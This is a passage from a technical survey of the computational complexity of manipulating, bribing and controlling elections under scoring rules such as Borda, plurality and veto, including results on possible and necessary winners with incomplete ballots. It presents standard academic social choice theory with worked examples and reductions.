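If the algorithm fills the ballot, no rival has more than T points, so p wins. If it stops early, no ballot can make p win. Suppose it stops at place i, having placed i − 1 candidates, including p. Then si more points would put any remaining candidate above T. On any ballot the voter might cast, the i − 1 placed candidates cannot fill the first i places, so at least one remaining candidate is in place i or higher. That candidate gets at least si points from the ballot and finishes above T. Since p cannot finish above T on any ballot, p loses.

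With m candidates, the algorithm fills at most m places and tries at most m candidates for each. Conitzer and Walsh point out in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that a voter with no particular p in mind can run it for each candidate in turn, from the favourite down, and stop at the first success.

The proof requires only that the scores never increase from left to right, so it doesn't matter how many of them are equal. A single ballot gives each rival one score, so each rival has a highest place it can take without beating p, and the voter only has to fit the rivals into the places. Under k-approval, the voter approves p and the k − 1 weakest rivals. Under Borda, the voter ranks p first and then the rivals from weakest to strongest. Both cases require sorting the totals only once. The same method works for a manipulator with weight w, since the weight multiplies every score on the ballot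 by w. With several manipulators, each rival receives a sum of scores, and filling the places one at a time can fail even when a successful manipulation exists.

Bartholdi and colleagues proved their result for any rule that gives each candidate a score, elects the highest scorer, and never lowers a candidate's score when a ballot ranks more rivals below it. Second-order Copeland, which chess federations have used to break ties, fails this last condition. It scores each candidate by the total number of head-to-head wins of the candidates it beats. Ranking a favourite first can therefore also help its rivals, and Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a successful lie is NP-complete under this rule. Conitzer and Walsh also list Baldwin's and Nanson's rules, which eliminate candidates by Borda score, as NP-hard for a single manipulator. These rules are therefore hard to manipulate in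 the worst case, while a single Borda count is easy to manipulate.

### How many honest votes a lie is worth

The algorithm is fast for every scoring rule, so computing time doesn't show which vectors are more exposed to one liar. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* compares them by how many extra honest votes would help a voter as much as a lie. The *manipulation leverage* of a rule is the smallest k such that a voter who adds k or more copies of their honest ballot always gets a result at least as good as any lie could produce. In the twelve-voter election, a second honest c > b > a ballot gives c 15 points and b 14, so that lie was worth one extra vote.

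Under Borda with m candidates, the leverage is m − 2, however many people vote. A ballot can put one candidate at most m − 1 points ahead of another. An honest ballot gives the candidate the voter prefers a lead of at least one point, so lying can add at most m − 2 points to that lead. Each extra copy of the honest ballot adds at least one point, so m − 2 copies add at least as much as any lie.

Suppose that in a plurality election with 101 voters, 50 vote for y, 50 vote for z, and the last voter prefers x to y and y to z. If the last voter votes for y instead of x, y wins. Honest copies of this voter would all vote for x, and x would need 50 of them to be sure of passing z. In general, the leverage of plurality is half of n − 1, rounded up.

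Other vectors can be scaled so that their scores run from 1 to 0. If a lie makes the voter's i-th choice win in place of the next one down, each honest copy narrows the gap between the two by the step between their scores, si − s(i+1). The lie gains at most 1 minus that step, so in the worst case it takes 1/(si − s(i+1)) − 1 copies to match it. The m − 1 steps add up to 1, so if they are unequal, at least one is smaller than 1/(m − 1), and more than m − 2 copies may be necessary. Borda does best here because its steps are all equal.

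When two neighbouring scores are equal, extra copies of a voter's honest ballot cannot separate the candidates in those two positions. The copies can then help only by electing someone the voter likes even better, and the number needed for that grows with the electorate. If s1 = s2, there may be no such candidate. For example, suppose all the voters rank x first and y second under veto, and ties go to y. One voter can elect x by ranking y last, but no number of extra honest ballots would remove the tie, so the leverage is unbounded.

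The formulas give these values for ten candidates and 10,000 voters:

| Rule | Distinct values | Manipulation leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 10 | 8 |
| Dowdall | 10 | 80 |
| Plurality | 2 | 5,000 |
| (2, 1, ..., 1, 0) | 3 | about 15,000 |
| Veto | 2 | unbounded |

Here the number of distinct values matters, though its effect is not smooth. The leverage stays bounded as the electorate grows only if all m scores are different. With more than K candidates, a K-valued rule repeats a score, so its leverage becomes arbitrarily high in a large enough electorate. But using three values instead of two is not in itself an improvement, as the fourth row shows.

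Either Borda or plurality has the lowest leverage of any scoring rule, though the proof covers only numbers of voters divisible by four. With m candidates and n voters, Borda has the lowest leverage when m − 2 is less than (n − 1)/2, and plurality does otherwise. For an eight-member committee choosing among 20 applicants, plurality has a leverage of 4 and Borda has a leverage of 18. No voting rule of any kind that treats voters alike and lets every candidate win in some election can keep its leverage below m − 2 for all numbers of voters.

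Borda's leverage can be this low only because the rule sometimes fails to elect the Condorcet winner, which was Condorcet's complaint about it. For odd n, any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner has a leverage of at least (n − 1)/2, the same as plurality's. These figures are worst cases, and leverage does not measure how often they occur. Plurality's 50 copies in 101, for example, require the other 100 voters to be split exactly in half.

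Another measure is the incentive ratio, the largest factor by which a lie can multiply a voter's satisfaction. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) proves that this ratio is infinite for every scoring rule that outputs a full ranking of three or more candidates, because a lie can raise a voter's satisfaction from zero to a positive value. The ratio therefore does not distinguish between the scoring vectors of these rules.

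### How much a liar must know

The 1989 algorithm assumes that the voter knows every other ballot. A small error can make the lie backfire. Suppose one of the two c > b > a voters among the original eleven had in fact voted a > b > c, so that a and b have 12 points each and c has 9. If the twelfth voter is honest, b wins with 13 points. If the twelfth voter instead submits c > a > b, then a, that voter's least favourite candidate, wins with 13 points to b's 12.

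Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, call a lie *safe* if, given the ballots the voter knows, it can never leave the voter worse off than voting honestly, whatever the other ballots are. They measure a rule by the smallest number of known ballots that can make a lie both safe and sometimes profitable. For every scoring rule with n voters and m candidates, where n is at least 2m, that number is between roughly n/m and n/2.

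Plurality is at the top of this range. The usual lie is to vote for someone other than one's favourite, which is safe only if the favourite cannot win. If the voter knows at most half of the ballots, the unknown ballots might put the favourite in a tie for first place, and the lie would then make the favourite lose.

Veto requires a manipulator to know the fewest ballots. The n voters cast one veto each, an average of n/m per candidate. If slightly more than n/m known voters have vetoed z, some other candidate must finish with fewer vetoes, so z cannot win. A voter who likes z least can then safely veto their second-to-last choice instead. With ten candidates, knowing a little over a tenth of the ballots can be enough.

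Plurality and veto both have two distinct values, so that number cannot explain the difference between them. How easily a few ballots can rule a candidate out matters more. For Borda, it is still an open question how many ballots a liar must know. Hartman and colleagues have a sharper upper bound that depends on the vector, but for Borda it also comes to n/2, while the lower bound remains n/m. All these numbers apply to the liar's luckiest case, in which the known ballots happen to form the right pattern, so a typical liar would need to know more.

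At the other extreme is a voter who knows nothing about the other ballots and considers only the best and the worst that could happen. Aziz and Lam (2021), in *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules*, call a rule *obviously manipulable* if a lie can improve either of these two outcomes. A scoring rule whose last score is zero is not obviously manipulable if

n > s1/(s1 − s2) + 1.

Suppose n − 1 voters put a candidate first. That candidate has at least (n − 1)·s1 points, and a rival can have at most (n − 1)·s2 + s1. The condition makes the first number larger than the second, so that candidate wins. The remaining voter therefore can't stop the others from electing whomever they like, and the best and worst possible outcomes are the same whatever ballot that voter casts.

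The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For Borda it requires more voters than candidates, yet Aziz and Lam show that Borda is never obviously manipulable. The same is true of plurality and of any rule, such as Dowdall, whose scores all differ and whose gaps between consecutive scores never grow from top to bottom. k-approval is obviously manipulable exactly when n is at most (m − 2)/(m − k), which means there are few voters and each approves nearly every candidate.

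Suppose three voters choose among five candidates under veto, and ties are broken in the order d, a, b, c, e. If a voter with the ranking a > b > c > d > e honestly vetoes e, d may win. If the voter vetoes d instead, e cannot win, because the other two voters would have to veto a, b and c with only two vetoes. The worst possible outcome for the lying voter therefore improves from d to c. When Aziz and Lam drew a million random rankings for three voters and 30 candidates, about 65% of them allowed an obvious lie under veto. The proportion falls as the number of voters grows, so the problem mainly affects small committees choosing among many candidates.

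Making all the scores different does not rule out obvious lies. With the vector (6, 5, 4, 0) and three voters, ranking a candidate last can work as a veto. If the other two voters rank that candidate first, it gets 12 points. To score less than 12, each of its three rivals may need a last place on one of those two ballots, but the ballots have only two last places between them. Aziz and Lam use this shortage to construct an obvious lie under a vector with four distinct scores for four candidates.

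## Voters with weights, 2002 to 2009

The 1989 algorithm finds a winning ballot for a single manipulator under any scoring rule. The problem is also easy for a coalition of voters with equal weights when there are few candidates, because only the number of members choosing each ranking matters. In *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* (2002), Conitzer and Sandholm showed that the problem can become hard when voters have different weights, as shareholders do.

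When voters have different weights, a coalition of manipulators must decide who casts which ballot. Suppose thirty manipulators want p to beat a and b, and each casts either p > a > b or p > b > a. If they all have the same weight, there are 31 cases to check, but if their weights all differ, there are 2^30, more than a billion. Each further manipulator doubles that larger number.

The hardness proofs, like the weighted Borda example, start from the partition problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. Showing that there are many cases to check would not prove that a problem is hard, because a clever algorithm may skip most of them.

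### Dividing the vetoes

The simplest reduction uses the veto rule with three candidates, where the candidate with the least veto weight wins. It starts from a list of numbers with sum 2K. One sincere voter of weight K ranks a > b > p, and each number in the list becomes the weight of one manipulator.

Candidate p starts with K vetoes, and a and b start with none. The manipulators gain nothing by vetoing p, so they divide their 2K vetoes between a and b. Candidate p wins only if a and b each get at least K vetoes, which means exactly K each, since there are only 2K to share. So p can win exactly when the manipulators can split into two groups of weight K, one ranking a last and the other b last.

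If the manipulators have weights 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2, then K, half their total weight, is 8. Those with weights 5 and 3 can veto a while the others veto b, and all three candidates tie. With weights 6, 5 and 5, K is also 8, but every split leaves a or b with at most 6 vetoes, so that candidate beats p. Sixteen voters of weight 1 could split evenly. *High-Multiplicity Election Problems* (Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, 2019) emphasises that a count of identical ballots can be split, but one voter's weight cannot.

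Conitzer, Lang and Sandholm published a version of this reduction in *How many candidates are needed to make elections hard to manipulate?* (2003). They required p to win alone, so they used 2K − 1 sincere voters who rank p last and doubled the manipulators' weights. In *Dichotomy for Voting Systems* (2005), Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra noticed a technical slip, since 2K − 1 separate ballots take too long to write out when K is large. Replacing these ballots with a single sincere voter of weight 2K − 1 fixes this.

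Conversely, manipulators can use a program for the partition problem to decide how to vote in a veto election. Suppose the sincere voters give a, b and p veto weights of A, B and C, and the manipulators have total weight W. Then p wins if each rival ends with a veto weight of at least C. The rivals' final weights add up to A + B + W, so p wins if they differ by at most A + B + W − 2C. *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009) uses this bound to turn three-candidate veto manipulation into number partitioning. In the reduction above, the bound is 0 + 0 + 2K − 2K = 0, so the split must be exact. A coalition with more weight than it needs has a larger bound and does not need an exact split. The same paper notes that every scoring rule with three candidates leads to a two-way partition, and that veto with m candidates leads to a partition into m − 1 groups.

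The hardness also depends on the weights being very large. For veto with three candidates, an algorithm can go through the manipulators in turn and list every total that the vetoes against a could reach. After manipulators of weight 5 and 4, the list is 0, 4, 5 and 9. It never has more than W + 1 entries, where W is the manipulators' total weight, so a hundred manipulators with weights up to 1,000 produce at most 100,001 totals. Faliszewski and colleagues, in their work on bribery, proved that for any fixed scoring vector, manipulation is in P if the running time may grow with the size of the weights and not just with their number of digits. The hardness results therefore give little protection to party blocks in a parliament or to most shareholders' meetings with three candidates. The lists grow quickly as candidates are added, because they have to record combinations of totals for several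 rivals.

### Which vectors are hard

Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra determined the complexity of weighted coalitional manipulation for every fixed scoring vector (s1, ..., sm). The problem is in P if s2, ..., sm are all equal, and NP-complete otherwise.

Manipulation is easy only when all the scores are equal or the vector is equivalent to plurality, as (5, 2, 2, 2) is. In the plurality case, the manipulators only need to vote for p.

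The hardness proof for three candidates is short. In a historical note in their 2007 article *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, which combined and extended the two earlier papers, Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang write that they, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, and Procaccia and Rosenschein each found the three-candidate result independently. In the version below, p wins ties.

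Subtract a constant so that the vector is (s1, s2, 0), with s2 above zero. Two sincere voters, each of weight (2s1 − s2)·K, rank a > b > p and b > a > p. For each number k on the partition list there is a manipulator of weight (s1 + s2)·k. Let X be the sum of the numbers whose manipulators rank a second. If every manipulator ranks p first, the totals, divided by s1 + s2, are

p: 2K·s1

a: 2K·s1 − K·s2 + X·s2.

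Candidate a ties or trails p only if X is at most K. Candidate b does so only if the sum of the remaining numbers, 2K − X, is also at most K. So X must be exactly K, and the manipulators have to solve the partition problem. The argument works only if s2 is positive, because otherwise X has no effect on the totals.

With more candidates, the manipulators have more places to fill, and the reduction has to keep them from using that freedom. Under 2-approval with candidates p, a, b and c, let one sincere voter of weight K approve a and c, and another of weight K approve b and c. Then p has 0 points, a and b have K each, and c has 2K. Manipulators with total weight 2K can tie p with c only if all of them approve p and none approves c. Each manipulator must then give the second approval to a or b, and neither candidate can take more than K additional points without beating p.

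Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra apply the same idea to any vector whose last score is zero and whose second score is positive. Their sincere voters give some rivals, like c, so many points that any more would lift them past p. These rivals fill all but one of the zero places on each manipulator's ballot. Other rivals start so far behind that the manipulators can safely put them in second place and the places just below it. On each ballot, either a or b takes the last zero, and the other gets at least the smallest positive score. The manipulators must therefore divide these unwanted points equally between a and b. In Borda with four candidates, one rival who is far behind takes second place, and a and b take the last two places, worth 1 point and 0 points.

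Moving p up a ballot never hurts p under a scoring rule, so a coalition that can win at all can win with p first on every ballot. The first score therefore does not affect how hard the problem is. The coalition only has to decide how to distribute s2, ..., sm among the rivals, and if these scores are equal, there is nothing to decide. The problem is hard when they are not all equal, a condition Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra call "diversity of dislike". Plurality, veto and 2-approval each have two distinct scores, but manipulation is easy under plurality and hard under the other two with three or more candidates (2-approval with three candidates is veto).

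The theorem extends to any scoring rule, pure or not, that has one vector for each number of candidates. Manipulation is easy only if, in every vector, all scores after the first are equal. One vector that breaks this condition makes manipulation NP-complete, because the reduction can use elections with that vector's number of candidates.

Weighted manipulation is already hard with three candidates under Borda and veto, but some other voting rules need more candidates before it becomes hard. Conitzer, Lang and Sandholm found that Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head wins and losses, is easy to manipulate with three candidates and hard with four. The same is true of maximin, which scores each candidate by its worst head-to-head result. With three candidates, a coalition that can succeed under either rule can also succeed with all its members casting the same ballot.

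A coalition has an easier task if it only wants to stop a candidate h from winning. For each rival, Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang's algorithm puts that rival first and h last on every manipulator's ballot and counts the points. No other ballots could give that rival a larger lead over h, so if h still wins every count, the coalition cannot stop it. This works for every scoring rule, with any weights and any number of candidates. For weighted coalitions that want a candidate p to win, *New Approximations for Coalitional Manipulation in General Scoring Rules* (Keller and Hassidim, 2017) gives an approximation algorithm with a bounded error in points.

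The 2007 article also connects weighted manipulation to forecasting. If each manipulator is replaced by a voter of the same weight who picks a ranking at random, and the sincere ballots stay the same, candidate p has some chance of winning exactly when the coalition could have made p win. Even deciding whether p's chance is above zero is therefore NP-hard for every scoring vector for which weighted manipulation is NP-hard.

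### Bribing weighted voters

Faliszewski and colleagues proved that, for weighted voters and a fixed scoring vector, bribery is in P if s2, ..., sm are all equal and NP-complete otherwise. The same condition separates the easy and hard cases of manipulation, even though a briber must choose the voters as well as their new ballots.

The hardness proof turns a manipulation problem into a bribery problem. Each manipulator gets an arbitrary ballot with p in last place, and the briber may change as many ballots as there are manipulators. The difficulty is that the briber might prefer to bribe a sincere voter. If sm is zero, bribing a sincere voter of weight w can improve p's position against a rival by at most 2·s1·w, since p may gain s1·w points and the rival may lose as many. Moving p from last to first on a manipulator's ballot gains at least s1 times that manipulator's weight. If every manipulator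 is at least twice as heavy as every sincere voter, the briber loses nothing by bribing only manipulators. The reduction ensures this by splitting heavy sincere voters into lighter ones with the same ballot, and by starting from a version of the partition problem in which no number is very small.

The easy cases take more work to prove for bribery than for manipulation, because bribing the heaviest voters first can fail even under plurality. Suppose candidate a has two voters of weight 4, b has one of weight 5, and the briber's preferred candidate p has one of weight 2. The briber can change one ballot. Bribing b's voter gives p 7 points, but a still has 8. Bribing one of a's voters gives p 6 points, against 5 for b and 4 for a.

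A better algorithm fixes a ceiling r and bribes the heaviest voters of each rival above r until that rival has at most r points. It then uses any remaining bribes on the heaviest remaining voters, and succeeds if p reaches r. It only needs to try ceilings equal to the totals a rival can have after losing some number of its heaviest voters, and there are few of these. In the example, a ceiling of 5 works.

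If each voter also has a price and the briber has a budget, bribery is hard even for plurality with two candidates. In the proof, every voter supports c and has a weight and a price that both equal a number on the partition list. The briber needs voters of total weight K and has a budget of exactly K. With both weights and prices, bribery is easy only for vectors whose scores are all equal. With prices but no weights, it is in P for every fixed vector, because a voter's price, unlike a weight, does not change how much the new ballot counts.

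### Adding and deleting weighted voters

Sweden introduced a voting system in 1866 that gave the wealthiest members of rural communities up to 5,000 votes each. In a tenth of the districts, three voters could decide the result. *Weighted Electoral Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2013) cites this case and studies organisers who can add or delete at most k voters, regardless of their weights.

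For a fixed scoring vector, control by adding voters and control by deleting voters are both NP-complete if the whole vector contains at least three distinct values, and in P if it contains one or two. Veto and 2-approval are therefore easy for these two kinds of control, although they are hard for manipulation.

Under 2-approval with four candidates, an organiser who adds voters to make p win only needs those who approve p. These voters fall into three groups, depending on whether they also approve a, b or c. Within a group, a heavier voter is always at least as useful, because no candidate gains on p from the ballot. The organiser therefore takes the heaviest voters from each group and only has to decide how many, which gives at most (k + 1)^3 combinations to try when up to k voters can be added. To delete voters, the organiser removes the heaviest of those who do not approve p. This works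 for t-approval with any fixed number of candidates, including plurality and veto.

This argument fails when there is a middle score, because a ballot can then help p against one rival and hurt p against another. Under Borda with three candidates, suppose the only registered voter has weight 1 and ranks b > p > a. Adding a voter of weight 1 with the ballot a > p > b puts all three candidates on 2 points, so p is among the winners. Adding a voter of weight 2 with the same ballot instead puts a on 4 points and p on 3, so p loses.

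In a reduction from partition, the registered voter has weight K, and the unregistered voters all rank a > p > b and have the numbers on the list as their weights. Candidate p starts K points behind b and K points ahead of a. Each unit of added weight gains p one point on b and loses it one point to a, so the organiser must add a total weight of exactly K. For deletion, all of these voters start registered, and the organiser must keep a > p > b voters with a total weight of exactly K. Vectors with unequal steps need additional sincere voters to adjust the starting totals.

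In control, the first score does matter. Manipulators can always rank p first, but an organiser has to take ballots as they are, and some may rank p below one rival and above another.

The results for four candidates are as follows, with "hard" standing for NP-complete.

| Rule | Vector | Distinct values in s2, s3, s4 | Distinct values in the whole vector | Manipulation | Bribery | Adding or deleting voters |
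|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | in P | in P | in P |
| Veto | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | hard | hard | in P |
| 2-approval | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | hard | hard | in P |
| Borda | (3, 2, 1, 0) | 3 | 4 | hard | hard | hard |

Any scoring vector that makes control of weighted voters hard also makes manipulation hard, because hard control requires at least three distinct values, and manipulation is already hard when there are two distinct values after first place. This does not hold for all voting rules. Under the rule that elects the Condorcet winner, or nobody if there is none, manipulation is easy because the manipulators can rank their preferred candidate p first, but control by adding or deleting weighted voters is NP-complete with three candidates.

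The polynomial-time results for control rely on a fixed number of candidates, which keeps the number of groups constant. If the number of candidates can grow, control by adding weighted voters remains in P under plurality, veto and 2-approval, but it is NP-complete under 3-approval, even when every voter has weight 1 or 3.

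## Elections with incomplete rankings, 2005 to 2012

In the elections so far, every sincere voter ranks all the candidates, but the question of who can win may come up before all the rankings are complete. Baumeister and Rothe (2018), in *Taking the Final Step to a Full Dichotomy*, give the example of a committee voting on the date of its next meeting. Some members vote and go on holiday, where they can't be reached, and then more dates become available. The remaining members want to know which dates can still win.

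In 2005, Kathrin Konczak and Jérôme Lang studied elections in which each voter gives a partial ranking, which may leave some pairs of candidates undecided. A completion extends every partial ranking to a full one without reversing any of the voter's comparisons. Konczak and Lang asked whether a given candidate is a *possible winner*, who wins in at least one completion, or a *necessary winner*, who wins in all of them.

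Suppose the two c > b > a voters among the original eleven have revealed only that c is their favourite. Under Borda, the result depends on whom they rank second, as it did with the two manipulators who wanted c to win. If both rank the same candidate second, that candidate wins, and if they split between a and b, all three candidates tie. So all three are possible winners and none is a necessary winner.

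If the two voters reveal nothing, c is a possible winner exactly when two manipulators could make c win. Coalitional manipulation is therefore the special case of the possible winner problem in which some ballots are blank and the rest are complete. Similarly, a coalition that casts the blank ballots can stop a candidate from winning exactly when that candidate is not a necessary winner. A fast algorithm for possible winners would also solve coalitional manipulation. The reverse is not necessarily true, because elections with blank ballots might be the easy cases.

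With weighted voters, the possible winner problem is at least as hard as weighted manipulation. With unweighted voters and a fixed number of candidates, it is in P. In 2005, its complexity was still open for unweighted voters and a growing number of candidates.

### Necessary winners

Xia and Conitzer, in *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*, give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding necessary winners under any scoring rule. To test a candidate p, the algorithm compares p with one rival r at a time and completes each ballot in the way that is worst for p against r. If the voter has not put p above r, the algorithm places r as high and p as low as the voter's comparisons allow. If the voter has put p above r, it leaves between them only the candidates whom the voter has put below p and above r. It then tries every allowed position for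 this block and keeps the one that is worst for p against r. Under Borda, every position gives p the same lead. Under 2-approval, p gains a point on r only if p is in the top two and r is not, so the algorithm looks for a position where both get a point or neither does.

Then p is a necessary winner if and only if no rival r ends up with a higher total than p in this way. Someone who collects votes by asking voters for one comparison at a time can run this test after each answer and stop as soon as there is a necessary winner.

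The algorithm can treat each ballot separately because it compares p with only one rival at a time. But a possible winner has to win against all its rivals in the same completion, and keeping one rival out of a position gives that position to another.

### Plurality is easy, 2-approval is hard

Konczak and Lang claimed that possible winners can also be found in polynomial time under every scoring rule. Betzler and Dorn use network flows to prove that this is true for plurality and veto. A flow network is a system of pipes with limited capacities that run from a source to a sink, and standard algorithms quickly find the largest flow it can carry.

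1. Put p first on every ballot where the voter has put nobody above p. This fixes p's total, T.
2. Run a pipe of capacity 1 from the source to each remaining ballot, since each of these must give its first place to someone.
3. Run a pipe of capacity 1 from each of these ballots to every candidate who could come first on it.
4. Run a pipe of capacity T from each rival to the sink, since no rival may have more than T first places.

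Candidate p is a possible winner if and only if one unit can flow through every remaining ballot. Suppose T is 2 and four ballots remain. Either a or b could be first on one ballot, only a could be first on two others, and either b or d could be first on the last. If the first ballot goes to a, then a has room for only one of the two ballots that must go to it. The flow algorithm then reroutes the first ballot to b, so all four ballots fit and p ties with a.

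Under veto, the algorithm puts p as high as possible on every ballot, counts the ballots that still rank p last, and checks whether the other ballots have enough last places for each rival to get at least as many.

Under 2-approval, if a voter ranks x above y, then y can get a point from that ballot only if x does. *The Complexity of Possible Winners on Partial Chains* (Chakraborty and Kolaitis, 2020) uses this fact in a short hardness proof. The proof starts from an NP-complete problem whose input is three groups of q elements each and a list of triples, each with one element from every group. The problem is to decide whether some q of the triples contain every element exactly once.

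Each element becomes a candidate, and the election also has p, a helper d and a filler. Each triple (x, y, z) becomes a partial ballot with x first, y second and the other candidates below them in a fixed order. The ballot leaves out z and d, who could go anywhere. Additional full ballots set the totals so that, if z and d stay below y on every partial ballot, each x and each y is one point ahead of p, each z is one point behind p, and d is q points behind p.

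For p to win, each x must lose a point, which happens only on a ballot where both z and d move above x. This requires at least q ballots, one for each x. Since d gains a point on each of these ballots and can gain only q points, there are exactly q of them. Each z can gain only one point, so these ballots involve q different z's. Each y must also lose a point, which requires z or d to move into the top two. Neither d nor any z can gain points on other ballots, so every y must lose its point on one of these q ballots. The q triples therefore contain every element once. Conversely, any solution to the puzzle shows how to complete the ballots.

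The full ballots that set the totals are arranged in blocks. In each block, the filler candidate stays in one place while the others rotate through the remaining places, so the others all score the same. Swapping the filler with a neighbour on one ballot then changes the neighbour's total by the difference between the scores for their two places. Most hardness proofs for scoring rules use a similar construction.

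Chakraborty and Kolaitis extend the proof to every 2-valued rule with at least two places worth a point and at least two worth nothing. They put x and y in the last two places worth a point, and z and d in the two places below. The construction doesn't work for plurality, which has only one place worth a point, or for veto, which has only one worth nothing.

### From the mistaken claim to the full classification

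In 2008 Xia and Conitzer corrected Konczak and Lang's claim by proving the possible winner problem NP-complete for rules whose vectors contain four consecutive scores that fall by equal amounts, followed by a lower score. Borda meets this condition. In their construction, each ballot has three candidates in neighbouring places and a fourth, w, who may go above or below them. When w goes below, the other three each move up one place. For p to win, w must go below on many ballots, but each of the others can move up only once. The drops between scores must be equal so that a candidate gains the same number of points by moving up, whether it is first of the three on a ballot or last.

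Betzler and Dorn removed that requirement by replacing one ballot with three and rotating the three candidates among them, so that each candidate gains the same total. This method covers every rule whose number of distinct values keeps growing. For rules with ever longer runs of equal scores, they needed several other reductions. By 2010 they had shown that the problem is NP-complete for every non-trivial pure rule except plurality, veto and possibly (2, 1, ..., 1, 0).

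Their proofs for similar vectors, such as (3, 1, ..., 1, 0), require the gap between the first score and the middle scores to differ from the gap between the middle scores and the last. In (2, 1, ..., 1, 0) the two gaps are equal. Baumeister and Rothe settled this case in 2010 and published the full proof in a journal in 2012. They reduce from the hitting set problem, which asks whether some k elements can be chosen so that every set in a collection contains at least one of them. In their election, each element has a chain of ballots. A candidate who is not ranked last on one ballot would score too many points if ranked first on the next, which forces the outcome on the ballot after that, and so on.

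Chakraborty and Kolaitis later found a simpler proof using the puzzle about triples. For each triple (x, y, z), a voter ranks every candidate except x, with y first and z last. If x is placed first, x gets 2 points, y gets 1 and z gets 0. If x is placed last, x loses two points, and y and z gain one each. The full ballots are chosen so that, when x is first on every incomplete ballot, each x is two points ahead of p and each y and z is one point behind. For p to win, the x's must lose 2q points in total, and the y's and z's can gain at most 2q without overtaking p. Every z must therefore gain a point, which happens only when x is placed last. This takes q ballots with x last, which account for all 2q points, so their triples must include every x, y and z exactly once.

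The possible winner problem is in P for plurality and veto and NP-complete for every other non-trivial pure scoring rule. The number of distinct score values does not determine the complexity, since 2-approval has two values, like plurality, but its possible winner problem is NP-complete, as it is for Borda.

Betzler and Dorn's theorem also covers rules that are not pure, provided that all their vectors are of the hard kind once there are enough candidates. They note that it extends to a rule with hard vectors for odd numbers of candidates and easy ones for even numbers. If the hard vectors become too rare, however, a reduction may not be able to produce an election that uses one.

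### Ballots with tiers

The number of distinct values does matter for partitioned ballots, which Kenig studies. On these ballots, voters sort the candidates into tiers and rank the tiers, but not the candidates within a tier. Star ratings have this form, and so do online shopping records, if one assumes that shoppers prefer items they bought to items they only put in the basket, and prefer those to items they only looked at.

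| Rule | Possible winner with tiered ballots |
|---|---|
| 2-valued | in P |
| (2, 1, ..., 1, 0) | in P |
| Other 3-valued rules | NP-complete, apart from one family left open in 2018 |
| Four or more distinct values | NP-complete |

The open family consists of vectors with a fixed number of twos, then ones, then a fixed number of zeros, where the twos and zeros together number more than two.

On a tiered ballot, it is always safe to put p at the top of its tier, because swapping p with the candidate there gives no rival more points. With other partial rankings, putting a candidate in its highest possible place can be a mistake. In Kenig's example, the scoring vector is (3, 1, 1, 0). Two voters rank a > b > c > d, two rank b > a > c > d, and a fifth specifies only that b is above a. The first four ballots give a and b 8 points each. If the fifth ballot puts a second, the highest place it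 can take, b is first and wins by 11 points to 9. If the ballot instead puts c first, b second and a third, a and b tie for the win with 9 points each.

After fixing p's total, Kenig's algorithm for k-approval computes how many points each rival would have if it took the best place in its tier on every ballot. A rival with more points than p must lose the difference. On each ballot, only the tier that contains both k-th and (k+1)-th place leaves open who gets a point, and the number of its members who get zero is fixed. For example, if places two to five form such a tier under 2-approval, one member gets a point and three get zero. The algorithm then uses a network flow to check whether these zeros can be assigned so that every rival loses as many points as it must.

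The same flow works for (2, 1, ..., 1, 0), because a rival can lose at most one point on any ballot. A tier includes both the first and last places only if it contains all the candidates, as on a blank ballot. There p takes first place, so every rival gets 1 or 0. If the vector began with two 2s, a rival could get either 2 points or 0 on a blank ballot, even with p in first place. With more distinct values, a small tier can span two drops in score, and Kenig's hardness proof uses the same exchange as above, in which x loses two points and y and z gain one each.

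The problem is easy for 2-approval when ballots are tiered, because tiers rule out the linked choices used in the hardness proof. Those choices are possible again when voters leave out candidates they don't know. For example, a film critic may have ranked every film she has seen, but an unseen film could belong anywhere in her list. Chakraborty and Kolaitis call such a ballot a partial chain, and prove that with partial chains the problem is still NP-complete for every pure rule except plurality and veto. Their reductions leave out at most two candidates per ballot.

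### How many undecided pairs make the problem hard

In *On the Exact Amount of Missing Information*, Dey and Misra (2017) ask how much each voter must leave undecided before the problem becomes hard. Their theorem applies to any rule whose scoring vectors grow in a regular way, and this includes all the common scoring rules.

| Rule | Distinct values | Undecided pairs per ballot at which the problem becomes NP-complete |
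|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | 2 | never |
| k-approval and k-veto, fixed k above 1 | 2 | 4 |
| (2, 1, ..., 1, 0) | 3 | m − 1 |
| (3, 1, ..., 1, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| Baseball's (14, 9, 8, ..., 1, 0, ..., 0) | 11 | 1 |
| Borda | m | 2 |

The differences between consecutive scores matter more here than the number of distinct scores. If a ballot leaves only one pair of candidates undecided, the two must be neighbours, and the order chosen decides which of them gets the higher score. If every ballot has at most one such pair and all the non-zero differences are equal, every choice that affects the scores shifts the same number of points, and a flow algorithm can determine whether a given candidate can win.

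Now suppose a vector of whole numbers has a large drop D and a smaller drop d. Dey and Misra reduce from a version of the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of "true" or "false" to the variables makes every clause in a list true. Each clause contains three literals (variables or their negations), and each literal occurs in exactly two clauses. For each variable, one ballot leaves open which of its two literals is ranked just above the large drop and which just below. The full ballots ensure that the lower literal can gain D + d − 1 more points without beating p, and the upper only d − 1. Each clause candidate must lose d points to one of its three literals, and only a lower literal has room for them. Since D is at least d + 1, a lower literal has room for 2d points, enough for both of its clauses. If the drops were equal, it would have room for only one clause.

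Under Borda, two undecided pairs are enough to let x fall below y and z, which costs x two points and gives y and z one each. Under (2, 1, ..., 1, 0), the score drops only after first place and before last place, so x can lose two points only if its order relative to all m − 1 other candidates is undecided. Under k-approval, the score drops only once. The 2-approval proof still works if each voter fixes everything except whether x and y come before z and d, which leaves four pairs undecided.

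### Voters in a policy space

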